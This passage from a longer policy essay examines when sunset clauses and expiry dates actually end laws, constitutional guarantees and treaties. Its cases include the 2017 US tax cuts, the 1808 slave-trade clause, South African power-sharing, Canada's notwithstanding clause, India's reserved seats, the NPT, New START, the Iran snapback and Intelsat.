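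A second theory is that an end date helps a bill to pass. Temporary bills do pass more often, as described earlier, but sponsors may add end dates when they expect trouble, which would distort the comparison. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) tried to correct for this by using the number of children a legislator has, which they assumed influences the use of sunsets but does not otherwise affect whether a bill passes. They estimate that a sunset raises the chance of passage by 60 per cent on average, and by about 20 per cent if the bill already has one.

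If that is a relative increase, it would raise the passage rate of permanent bills from 5 to 8 per cent, well below the 13 per cent for temporary ones. Even this smaller effect is uncertain, because legislators with many children may differ from others in age, seniority or party, all of which could affect whether their bills pass.

Underhill and Ayres tested whether a sunset helps people who disagree about a law's effects agree to a trial. Supporters expect the results to prove them right, and opponents get a second chance to fight the law. The experiment included ordinary sunsets and sunsets that depended on an evaluation. An ordinary sunset made people more confident that a law would work, and both kinds made them think Congress was less likely to keep a law that failed. As described earlier, however, support rose only for conservative laws. The evaluation-based sunset did no better than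 the ordinary one, although it fits the idea of a trial more closely. The participants were online volunteers, 52 per cent of them liberal, and experienced legislators might react differently.

Compromise between the parties cannot explain the end dates in the 2017 tax law, because no Democrat in either chamber voted for it. The end dates in the 2003 tax law settled a disagreement among Republicans over its official cost. Compromise better explains the Patriot Act's sunset, which addressed real doubts about what the government would do with its new powers.

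### Who loses when a tax break lapses

The most useful question about a promised expiry is who will lose from it and whether they are organised. The research credit goes largely to big companies with lobbyists, and over 34 years Congress renewed it retroactively after every lapse but one. In 2021 Congress enlarged the child tax credit for one year and paid it in full to the poorest families. Those families had no comparable lobby, and the enlarged credit ended on schedule. Child poverty, by the official measure that counts tax credits, rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022, partly because the larger credit had ended.

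Asking this question leads to the wrong prediction in two of the cases above. High earners are well organised, but they lost part of their tax cut in 2013. Insurers and hospitals lobbied to save the health credits and failed. In both cases, politicians who could block renewal did not depend on the people who would lose from expiry. Obama had campaigned on taxing high incomes, and the Republican senators' party had fought the Affordable Care Act since 2010. Predicting whether a measure will expire therefore also requires knowing who will be able to block renewal on the expiry date, which is hard to predict eight years ahead.

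A drafter might try to weaken resistance by shrinking a benefit gradually, so that less is lost when it expires. The 2017 law phased out a rule that let businesses immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment. The deductible share fell by 20 percentage points a year from 2023 and was due to reach zero in 2027. In 2025, when the share was 40 per cent, Congress restored the full deduction and made it permanent.

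## Time limits written into constitutions

Congress could make the 2017 tax cuts permanent because their end date was in an ordinary law. An end date in a constitution usually takes more votes to change, so it should be harder to escape. Two such limits worked as intended, ending power-sharing in South Africa and the protection of the American slave trade. Canada's five-year limit on overriding rights has a mixed record, and India has extended its reserved seats in parliament every decade since 1960.

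### The slave trade until 1808

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia said their states would not join a union that could stop them importing enslaved people. An early draft barred Congress from ever prohibiting the trade. A committee then proposed lifting the bar in 1800. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina moved to extend it to 1808, and the convention agreed by seven states to four. James Madison objected that twenty years would be long enough for the trade to do all the harm anyone feared.

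Until 1808, the bar on amendments prevented both opponents and supporters of the slave trade from changing how long its protection lasted. From that year Congress could ban the trade, but if it had done nothing, imports would have stayed legal wherever a state permitted them.

In December 1806, President Jefferson called for a ban on importing enslaved people. The House passed one by 113 votes to 5, and he signed it on 2 March 1807. It took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

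By then South Carolina was the only state that still permitted imports, and it had reopened its ports only four years earlier. Many northerners opposed the trade on moral grounds. Many planters in Virginia and Maryland opposed it because they had more enslaved workers than they could profitably use, and a ban on imports raised the price of those they sold further south. South Carolina and Georgia had only four of the 34 senators between them, and extending the protection would have required two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states.

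The U.S. Constitution's protection of the slave trade ended, and no other legal protection replaced it, but its expiry had limited benefit for the enslaved. Traders had twenty years' notice, and they brought roughly 40,000 people into South Carolina in the last four years before the ban. Smuggling continued afterwards because enforcement was weak. Slavery itself had no end date, and the enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to almost 4 million in 1860.

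### Power-sharing in South Africa

In 1992 talks on ending white rule in South Africa had stalled. F. W. de Klerk's National Party, which had governed since 1948, wanted a permanent share of power for minority parties. The African National Congress (ANC), led by Nelson Mandela, wanted majority rule. Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and a close ally of Mandela, proposed a compromise in an essay called *Negotiations: What Room for Compromise?*

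Slovo argued that the ANC had not defeated the government, which still controlled the army, the police and the civil service. People in all three could wreck a new democracy if they thought they had nothing to gain from it. He suggested a "sunset clause" that would make power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years, and an offer to protect officials' contracts or pensions, but he ruled out a permanent minority veto. Some senior ANC figures, including Pallo Jordan, thought he was conceding too much, but the ANC's executive adopted the main idea that November.

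Under South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim cabinet posts in proportion to its seats, and any party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. The cabinet had to seek consensus, but no party could veto its decisions.

The interim constitution also listed 34 principles that the final constitution would have to follow. One of them kept power-sharing in place until 30 April 1999. No majority, however large, could amend the principles, so the ANC could not win the election and then cancel the deal.

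Each side gained something it valued more than what it gave up. The National Party expected to lose the election, and the guarantee gave it a place in government during the years when its supporters most feared reprisals. White officials got time to retire or adapt. The ANC got a peaceful handover and the cooperation of people who knew how to run the state. In return, it had to share the cabinet for five years and could then expect to govern alone.

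In the April 1994 election, the National Party won 82 seats, two more than it needed to be sure of a deputy president. De Klerk took the post and his party got six ministries. The Inkatha Freedom Party, whose support was mostly Zulu, got three.

The National Party left the Government of National Unity three years early, while Inkatha stayed. De Klerk announced the withdrawal on 9 May 1996, the day after the Constitutional Assembly adopted the final constitution. He complained that the new constitution did not provide for joint decision-making in the executive after 1999, and said his party could do more in opposition.

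The National Party could not have extended the guarantee by itself. The final constitution needed the support of two thirds of the assembly's 490 members. The ANC had 312, 15 short, so it needed some votes from other parties, but it could easily block a clause it disliked. If the assembly had deadlocked, the dispute could have gone to a referendum with a 60 per cent threshold, and the ANC had won nearly 63 per cent of the vote in 1994. In the end the National Party voted for the constitution.

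By 1999 the party, renamed the New National Party, also had much less to gain from an extension. It won only 28 seats that year. Under the old rules it would have qualified for a few ministries, but the second deputy presidency would have gone to the rival Democratic Party.

This case counts as "ended". Inkatha ministers stayed in the cabinet after 1999, but only because the president chose to keep them. In 2024 the ANC lost its majority and, because it needed the votes, formed a coalition that it again called a government of national unity. Its partners had no constitutional right to their posts.

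### Canada's five-year overrides

Unlike the time limits in the previous two cases, which applied to a minority's protection, Canada's applies to a power that majorities use. Section 33 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare by simple majority that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. These include freedom of expression and religion, the rights of people accused of crimes, and equality rights. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33*, a declaration lapses after five years at most, but the legislature can re-enact it any number of times.

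*The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (Brosseau and Dodsworth, 2024) traces the five-year limit on each use of Canada's notwithstanding clause to a bargain in November 1981. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let the override cover fundamental freedoms only if each use would expire. Some negotiators also wanted to require a 60 per cent vote, but that idea was dropped. Peter Hogg, a leading constitutional scholar, expected the limit to force regular reconsideration, often after a change of government. A Canadian legislature can sit for five years at most, so voters normally get a say before each renewal.

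Quebec's government refused to sign Canada's 1981 constitutional agreement. In protest, it applied the Charter of Rights override to every existing law and to each new one until 1985. Each use of the override expires after five years unless the legislature re-enacts it. A different party won the 1985 election, and Quebec never re-enacted the blanket declaration.

In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against Quebec's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French. The province used the override to keep the ban for outdoor signs. When the override ran out in 1993, the same party was still in power, but it passed a new law, without an override, that allowed other languages as long as French was "markedly predominant". The outcome was "ended", and the deadline probably helped, since the government would have had to defend the ban in a new vote to keep it. A United Nations human rights body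 had also criticised the ban by then.

Less controversial overrides lasted much longer. In 1986 Quebec shielded public pension plans that treated men and women differently. This required two declarations, one against the Canadian Charter and one against Quebec's own charter of rights, whose override clause has no time limit. According to the appendix to Rousseau and Côté (2017), *A Quebec Perspective of the Notwithstanding Clause*, Quebec made the declaration against its own charter once, and it was still in force three decades later. Quebec re-enacted the declaration against the Canadian Charter in 1991, 1996, 2001, 2004, 2009 and 2014, and then once more, for a term ending in January 2025.

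For almost forty years, the five-year limit led to seven extra votes but did not change the result. Perhaps nobody had a strong reason to object to the pension rules, in which case renewal was harmless. Kahana (2023), in *The Notwithstanding Clause in Canada*, finds that most overrides in the Charter's first forty years served temporary or transitional purposes, or improved someone's position. He classes three as tyrannical, two of them from the last four years of that period.

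Quebec's best-known recent override protects its 2019 secularism law, Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The province renewed the override in June 2024 for another five years. The governing party had won 90 of the 125 seats in the 2022 election, or 72 per cent, so the 60 per cent threshold that negotiators discussed in 1981 would not have prevented the renewal.

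Other provinces used to avoid the clause. Canadian governments have invoked it 26 times since 1982, counting some bills that never became law, and 12 of those came after 2017. Quebec accounts for four of the 12, Ontario for three, Saskatchewan and Alberta for two each, and New Brunswick for one. Several had little or no lasting effect:

| Year | Province | Purpose of the law | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
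| 2018 | Saskatchewan | Fund non-Catholic pupils at Catholic schools | Passed but never took effect |
| 2019 | New Brunswick | Require proof of vaccination | Legislature rejected the bill |
| 2021 | Ontario | Limit political advertising before elections | Courts struck it down under voting rights, which the clause cannot override |
| 2022 | Ontario | Stop a strike by education workers | Repealed soon after it passed |
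| 2023 | Saskatchewan | Give parents more control over matters at school, including pupils' pronouns | In force, with a court challenge pending |
| 2025 | Alberta | End a teachers' strike | Passed |

About half of the bills invoking the clause since 2018 went from introduction to final approval in less than a month. Few of these overrides have reached an expiry date yet, so it is too early to calculate their renewal rate.

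On 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada settled part of the dispute over Quebec's secularism law. Six of seven judges found in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* that the province had used the override validly. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature can use it without first losing in court or giving a substantive justification, according to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). The federal government had argued that a temporary override could not suspend rights indefinitely. The ruling leaves the merits of an override to legislators, so the main check on repeated renewal is still the vote every five years.

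The judges did unanimously reject one part of the law, a ban on face coverings for members of Quebec's legislature. The ban infringed democratic rights, to which the override does not apply.

The court was less clear about whether judges may declare that a law violates the Charter while an override keeps it in force. CBA National reports a vote of four to three in favour. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that this is a binding ruling, because only one of the four had to decide the question to resolve the case. Nine judges will hear a Saskatchewan appeal on the same issue in March 2027. A declaration would not suspend the law, but it would give legislators and voters an independent finding to consider before the override's next renewal, which is due in 2029 for Quebec's secularism law.

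### India's reserved seats

India's constitution reserves seats in the lower house of parliament and in state assemblies for the Scheduled Castes (communities once treated as untouchable) and the Scheduled Tribes (indigenous communities). Article 334 originally set these reservations to expire ten years after the constitution took effect in January 1950. India's better-known quotas in public jobs and universities have no end date.

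B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution and was born into an "untouchable" caste, would have preferred a longer term. He accepted ten years but told the assembly that the Scheduled Castes could find ways to keep their protection if they still needed it.

Parliament has extended the reservations at all seven expiry dates, most recently to January 2030. Each extension is a constitutional amendment, so it needs the support of two thirds of the members voting in each house and a majority of each house's total membership, and half of the state legislatures have to ratify it. The latest extension passed in December 2019 with more than 350 votes in the lower house, 163 in the upper house and none against in either.

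Opposing the reservations for India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes would lose a party votes and gain it very little. The two groups make up about a quarter of the population and have 131 of the 543 elected seats in the lower house. Only members of the relevant group can stand in a reserved seat, but all voters in the constituency can vote, so all parties compete for these seats. Ending the reservations would not give the seats to any particular party, and it would put 131 sitting members at risk of losing theirs.

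Some critics from the Scheduled Castes say that reserved seats serve the dominant parties. Kanshi Ram, who founded a party to represent the Scheduled Castes, argued in 1982 that candidates for these seats depend on other castes' votes, so the system favours people who are loyal to the dominant parties. If he was right, those parties had their own reason to keep it.

The deadlines have led to little review. Governments have justified successive extensions in almost the same words, acknowledging considerable progress but stating that the original grounds for reservation still exist. Their official reasons include no test for when those grounds would cease to exist. In 2023 India's Supreme Court agreed to consider whether Parliament may keep extending the period.

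Article 334 also set a time limit on nominated seats for a much smaller group, Anglo-Indians (people of mixed European and Indian descent), and those seats did end. The president could nominate up to two Anglo-Indians to the lower house, and state governors could nominate one to each assembly. Parliament extended this power six times alongside the reservations but left it out of the 2019 amendment, so it lapsed in January 2020. The government said the last census had counted only 296 Anglo-Indians, a figure the community rejected as far too low. Some opposition members defended the nominated seats, but voting against the bill would have meant voting against extending the reservations too.

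### When a higher threshold matters

The table scores the main provisions and shows what it would have taken to extend each one.

| Provision | Needed for extension | Who wanted one | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US slave-trade protection | Constitutional amendment, impossible before 1808 | Slave importers, mainly in the Deep South | Ended in 1808 |
| South African power-sharing | Two thirds of the Constitutional Assembly | National Party | Ended in 1999 |
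| Quebec sign-law override | Simple majority | Supporters of French-only signs | Ended in 1993 |
| Quebec pension overrides | Simple majority | Successive governments | Renewed seven times |
| Quebec secularism override | Simple majority | Governing party | Renewed in 2024 |
| Indian reserved seats | Two thirds in both houses and half the states | All major parties | Renewed seven times |
| Anglo-Indian nominations | The same | A small community and some opposition members | Renewed six times, then ended in 2020 |

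Support for renewal did not clearly lie between a half and two thirds in any of these cases, and a two-thirds rule changes the result only in that range. The slave importers and the National Party would have lost even under simple majority rule, and India's reserved seats would have survived almost any threshold. These are only four countries, and the rule might well decide a closer contest. Still, the two endings people most often cite as successes for constitutional sunsets would probably have happened without the extra protection.

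The US ban on the slave trade and India's extensions of its reserved seats happened because a majority was waiting for the date. This mattered more than the default outcome. In the United States, Congress had to pass a new law to stop the trade, and it did so about ten months before the date. In India, the reserved seats would have ended if Parliament had done nothing, but it has extended them every time. Canada's override is different because the majority that benefits from it also controls its renewal. It has tended to lapse when a government changed its mind or lost office.

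Entrenchment had a clearer effect before the expiry date. Opponents of the slave trade could not ban it early, and the ANC could not expel the National Party from the cabinet after winning the election. Without that protection, South Carolina and the National Party would have had much less reason to accept a temporary guarantee and might have held out for a permanent one.

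## Treaties with a fixed term and what happened when it ran out

A large enough majority can extend a time limit in a constitution, but extending a treaty usually takes the consent of every government involved, because a state takes on only the obligations it accepts. If the governments disagree about whether a treaty has expired, there may be no court that can settle the matter.

### How a treaty ends

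The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. A treaty can end in the way its own text provides, for example on a fixed date, or at any time if all the parties consent. The text may also let one state withdraw after giving notice, and a treaty between many states usually continues without that state. If the text has no provision for ending or withdrawal, by default the treaty continues and no state may leave, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it.

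A state can also try to get out of a treaty by arguing that circumstances have changed fundamentally. It has to show that nobody foresaw the change, that the old circumstances were an essential reason for agreeing, and that the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. This rarely works. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that the fall of communism and new environmental knowledge had ended a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube.

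Treaties rarely end because they have achieved their aim. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight arms-control and environmental regimes as possible models for AI agreements. None lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once the problem is solved. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, they no longer have to perform a treaty after it expires, but the rights and legal situations it created while in force survive. Many investment treaties go much further and protect existing investments for ten or twenty years after the treaty ends. Lawyers call this provision a "sunset clause", although it does nearly the opposite of a sunset clause in a statute.

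### Why states choose a fixed term

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) reports that most have a fixed term. *The Continent of International Law* (2016) puts the share at over 80 per cent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. Permanent agreements usually offer another way out. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) finds that 70 per cent of the sample allow withdrawal and 19 per cent have an escape clause, which gives temporary relief from an obligation. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or limited term.

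Koremenos argues that a temporary promise is often more credible than a permanent one when the future is hard to predict. A government can sign a permanent deal in good faith, then have strong reason to break it when a price shock or a new technology makes the terms bad for it. If the deal runs for five years, the government may do better to wait for the next negotiation than to cheat. *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (Koremenos, 2016) bases this argument on the absence of any authority above states, which makes broken promises a greater danger than in domestic law. Consistent with the theory, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) finds that fixed terms are more common when uncertainty is high and states are averse to risk, and less common when renegotiation is expensive.

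Her main example is coffee. In 1962 exporting and importing countries agreed on export quotas to raise and stabilise its price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow quickly and wanted room to do so. Permanent quotas would have been almost impossible to negotiate, so the agreement ran for a limited time. New agreements followed in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

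Koremenos compares the end of the coffee cartel to ending treatment for a broken limb once it has healed, because Latin American economies had diversified and the United States no longer needed to prop up its Cold War allies. That is a generous reading, given that the quotas collapsed in 1989 because members could not agree on new shares, and coffee prices then fell sharply.

A fixed term also seems to speed up negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. Governments probably bargain harder over provisions they expect to be permanent.

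None of this shows how often fixed-term treaties end. Many lead straight to another agreement, as the coffee agreements did, so treaties with an expiry date are much more common than treaties whose substance ends on that date.

### The European Coal and Steel Community

In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could tax producers, fine companies and limit output in a crisis. The treaty was to last fifty years from its entry into force, and it expired on schedule on 23 July 2002.

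When the coal and steel treaty expired in 2002, the authority it had created was no longer a separate body. In 1967 the member states had merged it with the executive of the European Economic Community, which had a permanent treaty, and its staff had worked for the European Commission since then. The coal and steel treaty had overridden the permanent one where they overlapped. Once it expired, the ordinary European rules on competition, subsidies and trade applied to both industries. On the day of expiry, the member states' ministers adopted a new regulation on subsidies for coal mines. The committee that had represented producers, workers and consumers became part of the European Economic and Social Committee.

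The Community also left about €1.6 billion, mostly from its levy on producers. Governments decided to keep the capital intact and spend the income on coal and steel research. They put this in a protocol to the Treaty of Nice, but Irish voters had rejected that treaty in a referendum and it was not in force by July 2002. In case this happened, the governments had separately decided in February to let the Commission manage the assets for them in the meantime. The research fund still makes grants.

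In December 2002 the Commission fined a group of Italian steelmakers for fixing prices before the treaty expired, citing the expired treaty as its authority. A European court annulled the decision in 2007 because that authority had lapsed. The Commission fined the companies again in 2009, using the same power under general competition law, and the EU's highest court accepted this approach in a similar case in 2011.

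This case counts as "carried over". Expiry ended very little and caused little disruption because the member states had already moved the Community's work elsewhere.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent. Italy, West Germany and others hesitated to renounce nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would work. The two sides compromised on a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970.

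The clause allowed the conference to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods". It did not include an option to end the treaty, and lawyers disagreed about what would happen if the conference failed to decide. The decision needed a majority of all parties and would bind the rest, which is rare in a treaty.

When the conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April 1995, the treaty had 178 parties, so a majority of 90 could decide how long to extend it. Canada gathered signatures from more than 100 parties in favor of indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year terms, which would have let them judge the nuclear powers' progress on disarmament before each renewal.

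Supporters of indefinite extension could have won a vote, but Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who chaired the conference, feared that a divided vote would leave a large minority with little loyalty to the treaty. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its nuclear weapons, proposed a compromise in which the conference would extend the treaty indefinitely but also adopt a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process.

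The nuclear powers agreed to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, to seek a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. Arab states also wanted action on Israel, which had stayed outside the treaty, so the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. On 11 May the conference adopted the package without a vote. The text on extension recorded only that a majority supported extending the treaty, so opponents did not have to endorse it.

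The non-nuclear states gave up a deadline that would have fallen in 2020, and the promises they received in exchange remain largely unfulfilled. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, negotiators have not produced a treaty on fissile material for weapons, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. If the nuclear powers had needed a renewal in 2020, they would have had more reason to keep those promises.

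It is uncertain how much more, because most non-nuclear states benefit from the treaty's restraint on their neighbours, and letting it lapse would have hurt them as much as the nuclear powers. They can still leave on three months' notice. Only North Korea has done so, in 2003, and Finke notes that many other parties do not recognise its departure. The treaty's outcome is classed as "made permanent".

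### New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It was to last ten years, and the parties could extend it for up to five more. They extended it for the full five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending what remained of inspections and data exchanges, but said it would respect the limits. Any further extension would have required an amendment or a new treaty, which would probably have needed the approval of two thirds of the US Senate.

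Countries sometimes kept to older arms agreements after they expired. A five-year agreement on missile launchers ran out in October 1977, and the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that they would keep to it while they negotiated a replacement. In September 2025 President Putin similarly offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in their arms-control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. The talks made little progress. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had rejected Moscow's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China.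 A source told the newspaper that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

Each side has an interest in blaming the other, and much of the detail comes from Russian officials. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), an article for a Russian state broadcaster, quotes Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva as saying that the United States was ready to return stored warheads to service and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*),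 but a statement of that kind sets no numerical limit on any country's arsenal.

New START was renewed once and then ended. Its cap on extensions held because neither government could lift it alone, whereas a legislature can lift a cap in an ordinary statute. The United States and Russia could still have kept the limits informally, as Washington and Moscow did with the SALT I limits in 1977, and they may be doing so in part. Without inspections, it is hard to tell how many warheads each has deployed.

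### The disputed end of the Iran resolution

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 restricted Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It was a political agreement, not a treaty, but the UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which also lifted the sanctions imposed by earlier resolutions. Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, and the Council would then stop treating Iran's nuclear programme as a special case.

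The resolution had a second time limit, in a procedure known as snapback. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under snapback Britain, France or the United States could restore them by vetoing the resolution to continue relief, and Russia and China could not stop them.

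On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany gave notice that started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted on 19 September to continue sanctions relief, and only four supported a Russian and Chinese proposal on 26 September to delay the decision by six months. According to the three European governments, the old sanctions returned the following night. Those sanctions have no expiry date, and their return cancelled the expiry of Resolution 2231, which had been due on 18 October.

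Iran, Russia and China replied that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by failing to keep their side of the deal and by skipping its procedure for resolving disputes. On 18 October they declared that the resolution and all its restrictions had expired.

The European reading fits the text better. The resolution required only that a participant believe there had been a serious breach, and Iran had been enriching uranium far beyond the agreed limit. Iran's supporters could fairly answer that the United States had abandoned the deal first, in 2018. But no court could give a ruling that bound both camps. The International Court of Justice could have given an advisory opinion if a UN body had asked for one, but governments could have ignored it. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days, while Russia and China treated the UN sanctions as void. Governments therefore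 disagree about whether the restrictions continued under the older resolutions or ended.

### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a rare case in which a dominant member gave up control as it had promised. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives a detailed history. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. It invited others to join, mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and gain influence in developing countries.

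In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements for a global satellite communications system. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, based on its international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' combined share guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5 per cent. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

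The allies had some protection, because fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of the American share, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

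The allies accepted these terms because the United States also promised to renegotiate them. The interim agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, followed by a conference that the United States had to convene. The final terms would give every party a say in policy. The target date for those terms was 1 January 1970, but the interim agreements stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, so the United States could have kept its majority by dragging out the talks.

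Negotiations to replace Intelsat's interim agreements began in February 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia drafted the compromise that broke the deadlock, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years after the target. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, regardless of how much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ran until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional networks, which had been prohibited under the interim agreements.

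The United States complied because by 1969 it already had most of what it wanted. Its early majority had let it choose satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator, which suited developing countries because these satellites need simpler ground stations. The network reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the moon landing. American negotiators had expected from the start to make concessions later in exchange for early control, and had tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

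Refusing would also have harmed American interests. Foreign governments had to build or permit the ground stations, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. An American attempt to take permanent control would have undermined the propaganda victory that was the point of the project. The Soviet Union had proposed a rival system in 1968, and European countries were developing their own satellites.

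The United States also gave up less than one would infer from the vote shares. It remained by far the largest member, and Western Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, so France and Germany had to use an American rocket for their joint satellite in 1974. Keeping control over the launchers its partners needed made the loss of the majority easier for Washington to accept. The American majority counts as "ended", though three years late.

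### When nobody stands above the parties

| Agreement | Term | Needed to continue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel treaty | 50 years | Consent of all members | Carried over in 2002 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then a conference | Majority of parties | Made permanent in 1995 |
| New START | Ten years | Consent of both parties, for up to five years | Renewed in 2021; ended in 2026 |
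| UN resolution on Iran | Ten years | New Security Council resolution | Disputed since 2025 |
| US majority in Intelsat | Until permanent terms replaced it | Nothing | Ended in 1973 |

Renewal becomes less likely as the number of governments that must agree grows. Suppose each party has a 90 per cent chance of favouring an extension, independently of the others. If all must consent, the chance of extension is 81 per cent with two parties and 35 per cent with ten. With the 178 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chance would be practically zero, but extension would be almost certain under majority rule. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme. Even so, the treaty's drafters made its extension much more likely by letting a majority decide.

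An expiry date is more likely to bind when extending the treaty requires unanimity, because any party can insist on it. Binding expiry is useful when it ends a power, such as a government's power to surveil its citizens, but harmful when it ends a restraint. The expiry of New START left the United States and Russia free to build up their arsenals.

Domestic law also has courts with the authority to interpret expiry dates, such as the one that ruled against Yahoo in 2008. States rarely have to submit to a court unless they have agreed to its jurisdiction, and the parties to the Iran dispute had not.

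When no court can enforce a treaty's terms, the other parties need leverage. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat while it still needed foreign ground stations, radio frequencies and goodwill. If it could have run a global network without its partners, they would have had only its promise to rely on.

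## Constituent assemblies that could extend their own mandate

An end date for a constituent assembly, a body that writes a constitution, can be as hard to enforce as one agreed between governments. Courts and legislatures normally enforce deadlines, but the assembly decides what powers they will have. It can therefore claim that no existing rule binds it, including its own end date.

### Why a deadline may not bind

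The claim goes back to Emmanuel Sieyès, a leading theorist of the French Revolution. He distinguished the constituent power, which makes a constitution, from the constituted powers that a constitution creates, such as a parliament. According to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, Sieyès argued that a constituted power that could restrict the assembly would be a judge in its own case.

Congress asked the American convention of 1787 to revise the Articles of Confederation, which required every state legislature to approve a change. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and decided that approval by special conventions in nine of the 13 states would be enough. They had good reason to bypass the state legislatures, which stood to lose power and would probably have refused. But as the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) observes in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*,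 a rule does not constrain an assembly that can ignore it.

Deadlines are especially easy for constituent assemblies to ignore. An assembly can change a deadline it set itself, and if the body that convened it set the deadline, the assembly can claim to outrank that body.

In practice, assemblies are less free than the theory implies. In Argentina, Congress limited what the 1994 assembly could change, through a law based on a pact between government and opposition. In Iceland, an elected 25-member council drafted a constitution in four months and voters backed it in an advisory referendum in 2012, but parliament never adopted it. An assembly depends on soldiers, judges and officials to carry out its decisions. Its closing date binds if they stop obeying it after that date, even if the assembly believes it has the authority to continue.

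### Elster's case for a separate assembly

Elster argues that ordinary legislatures should not write constitutions, because people tend to give a large role to the institution they belong to. The parliaments that wrote the Polish constitution of 1921 and the French one of 1946 both tried to weaken the executive and strengthen parliament. French voters rejected the first draft in 1946, probably in part for this reason.

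In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, Elster says he thinks legislators have too little time to write a constitution. He contrasts the American convention of 1787, which worked only on the constitution, with the French assembly of 1789, which kept breaking off to pass laws and increasingly to run the country. He also recommends a time limit, so that no group can win concessions just because it can hold out longer than the others.

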